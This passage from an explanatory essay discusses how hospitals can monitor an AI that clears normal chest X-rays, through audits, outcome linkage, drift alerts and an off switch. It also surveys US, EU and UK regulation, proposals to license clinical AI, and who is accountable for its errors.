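During full review, the hospital learns of an AI error whenever a radiologist corrects one. When radiologists stop reading the cleared X-rays, corrections of those X-rays fall to zero even if the AI is getting worse. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) recommends tracking how often clinicians override a system, how its performance changes over time, and how it differs between groups of patients. Clinicians can't override results they don't review, so the hospital needs other sources of information about the cleared X-rays.

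The most direct method is a random audit. Suppose a fault raises the AI's critical misses from 1 to 5 per 1,000 cleared X-rays. The table shows how well three months of auditing would detect it.

| Cleared X-rays audited | Number checked in three months | Misses that trigger full review | Chance of a false alarm without a fault | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 2 | 4% | 44% |
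| 30% | 900 | 3 | 6% | 83% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 7 | 3% | 99% |

These figures assume that the auditors catch every miss. The faulty AI would make about 15 critical misses in those three months, and a hospital auditing 10% of cleared X-rays would probably not have reacted by then. Auditing 30% works much better but would cause a false alarm about once every four years. Auditors should read the X-rays without knowing what the AI decided, which the hospital can arrange by mixing cleared X-rays with flagged ones.

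The hospital can also link the X-rays to later scans, hospital admissions, deaths and cancer registrations. This catches errors outside the audit sample, but sometimes slowly. A patient with a missed collapsed lung may return within hours, while a small lung cancer may take years to cause symptoms. Some patients will go to another hospital, so the linked data has to include other hospitals' records.

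Alerts for changes in the AI's inputs and outputs can reveal a problem sooner than audits. The hospital takes about 770 chest X-rays a week, and the AI normally clears about 231 (30%). If a change in scanner settings raised that share to 40%, the AI would clear about 308, far beyond normal variation. The hospital could notice within a week, before an audit had found any misses. A flu outbreak could also change the figure, so staff would need to check whether an alert was caused by a fault. This alert would not detect a fault that made the AI miss more disease while clearing the same number of patients.

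All this monitoring depends on the AI staying the same, so the hospital should freeze the version it tested. The maker then can't install an update until the new version has passed the test on local records and a silent trial. But the frozen version may keep an error that the maker has already fixed in a newer one.

Somebody also needs the authority to switch the AI off without asking a committee. The hospital should name that person and a deputy, and write down the triggers in advance, so that nobody has to argue after three misses about whether that is too many. Switching the AI off will work only if radiologists can take back about 33 X-rays a day. A hospital that has used the savings to cut radiologists' posts may be unable to restore review.

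### What US rules require

A hospital can't take all these steps on its own, because in most countries a regulator decides which uses the maker may sell the AI for. In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a medical device. If the FDA has authorised a product to assist radiologists, the maker would normally need a new authorisation before selling it to report X-rays without a radiologist.

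Different rules can apply to an LLM that reads referral letters and suggests diagnoses. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions the software has to meet:

- It doesn't analyse images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
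- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. Programs for urgent decisions fail this condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check them, and the agency warns that automation bias grows under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack could therefore escape device regulation, while software that predicts one within 24 hours could not. The law firm Covington says in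 *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not defined "time critical".

The new version is looser in one respect. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation, but the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. This change may make automation bias more likely, because a list reminds the clinician that there are alternatives.

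The exemption requires that a clinician be able to review the recommendation, but it doesn't require evidence that clinicians do review it or that they catch errors. A maker can't use the exemption for a system meant to act without a clinician, because it would replace the clinician's judgement. Products designed for less oversight are more likely to need the FDA's authorisation.

### What European and British rules require

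Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The text of Article 14 doesn't require a radiologist to approve every report, so random audits and a working off switch might be enough. Regulators haven't yet settled whether they are enough for an AI that reports X-rays without a radiologist.

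Hospitals must also follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" under Article 26, as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*. A hospital that let an AI report alone when the instructions call for a radiologist would be breaking the Act, even if the AI did well in the hospital's own tests. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An AI that reads X-rays must also meet the EU's separate rules for medical devices, where its classification depends on the purpose its maker states.

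Dennstädt and colleagues expected the duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, and cited a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. The EU has since postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which should include most medical devices. The medical-device rules apply in the meantime.

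The United Kingdom is moving towards a staged approach but has not yet changed the law. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), from the country's medicines and devices regulator, describes the recommendations of a commission chaired by Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial. Under the commission's central proposal, which it compares to learner drivers' L-plates, a new model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation once it had performed safely in real use. The regulator would then keep monitoring it for as long as hospitals used it.

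The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to *AI In Healthcare* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG. *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that this did not immediately change the law. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that makers still register many AI products in the lowest risk class on their own declaration, a practice the commission criticised.

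Two of the recommendations would help the hospital in the example. The first is that the regulator approve plans for changes in advance, which Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* says the FDA already does. Each plan would state which updates the maker may install and within what limits. This is a compromise between never updating the product and letting it change unnoticed. The hospital would still have to check each new version on its own patients. The second is that makers have a way to report a drop in a product's performance. A single hospital might need months of auditing to detect a fault that the maker could find within days by combining data from fifty hospitals.

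### Licensing AI like a doctor

Device regulators mostly authorise a product for a stated use, which suits software that reads X-rays better than an LLM that can attempt almost any medical task. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, 2026), Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel therefore propose licensing autonomous AI much as governments license doctors.

Bergman described to Penn LDI how an AI could be licensed in stages. It would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, much as a new doctor does during residency, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for defined tasks in that setting, which might include taking histories but not prescribing. The licence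 would last one or two years, and monitoring would continue. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would set the standard, and states could not override its certification.

One argument for the proposal is the shortage of doctors. Bergman argues that AI that only assists doctors can't make up for the shortage, because the number of doctors still limits how many patients they can see. He also wants to replace rules that vary from state to state. There are more than 250 bills on clinical AI in at least 47 states, according to a piece that Penn LDI (2026) republished in part.

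The supervised period is the strongest part of the plan, because it tests the AI on real patients in the place where it will work. The exams add much less, because they test whether the AI can answer when given the facts of a case, which is what LLMs already do best. A person who can pass them can usually also remember to order a blood test, but the models in Fang and colleagues' benchmark often named the right diagnosis and still skipped a required step. A licence of a year or two is also too long for models that change every few months, unless each substantial update requires a new test.

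*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) contains an earlier licensing proposal. In an editorial on it, Rittenberg (2025) objected that the proposal left critical details unresolved. One such detail is how many supervised cases any licence should require. Without that number and a limit on serious errors, "adequate performance" could be judged on 100 cases or 10,000.

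Health workers have attacked the idea more broadly, although their main target is the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model state law from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank. The act would give developers a final decision within 90 days of a complete application and includes a two-year provisional licence. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a US union that represents nurses, the family medicine resident Michael Massey predicts that fewer doctors will choose primary care if hospitals hand primary care visits to AI. If he is right, licensing could worsen the shortage it is meant to relieve. He also says the bill holds no one accountable when an AI makes a mistake.

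### Who answers for the decision

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman think accountability is a reason to keep doctors in charge of treatment however accurate AI becomes. They hold this view even though both have helped run studies in which AI scored higher than doctors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

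Parsons and Rodman distinguish a diagnosis from a decision about what to do. Suppose an X-ray shows a small spot on the lung of an 85-year-old with severe heart failure. A guideline may recommend a biopsy, but the patient may prefer not to risk a collapsed lung to find a cancer that is unlikely to be what kills them. No accuracy study can show which choice is correct, because that depends on what the patient wants. When a doctor departs from the standard answer, Parsons and Rodman write, "someone must answer for that deviation". They add that a clinician who has to answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

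That last claim could be tested, and it may not always favour the patient. A doctor might order the biopsy to avoid blame. The rest of the argument is about what patients are owed, so better AI wouldn't refute it.

It applies much less to the hospital's normal X-rays. Whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung is mostly a question of fact, and the referring doctor still decides with the patient what to do next. Parsons and Rodman also say that accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision". By that test, a radiologist who signs hundreds of AI reports without looking closely isn't accountable in any useful sense.

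The alternative is to make organisations answer for the AI. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* notes that an AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so it can't be sued there, but a hospital or a manufacturer can. Bergman says the institution that deploys an AI should carry "real responsibility". The British commission wants contracts to divide duties between makers and hospitals, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as quoted by HTN. The commission also wants the regulator to be able to fine makers who break the law.

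Holding the maker and the hospital responsible for errors in reading X-rays has a clear advantage. A radiologist can apologise for a missed cancer, but only the maker can correct the underlying fault in every hospital, and only the hospital can decide to bring back full review. An organisation that pays for missed cancers also has a reason to look for them.

It works less well for the patient with the spot on the lung, who needs someone to discuss the choice with before anything goes wrong. Compensation afterwards is no substitute, and the law may not reliably provide it. Mondaq reports that when the commission asked for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group said the liability rules were insufficient or had significant gaps. Until those gaps close, a hospital that stops reviewing normal X-rays should settle in its contract who pays for a missed cancer, and tell patients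 whom to contact if they think the AI was wrong.
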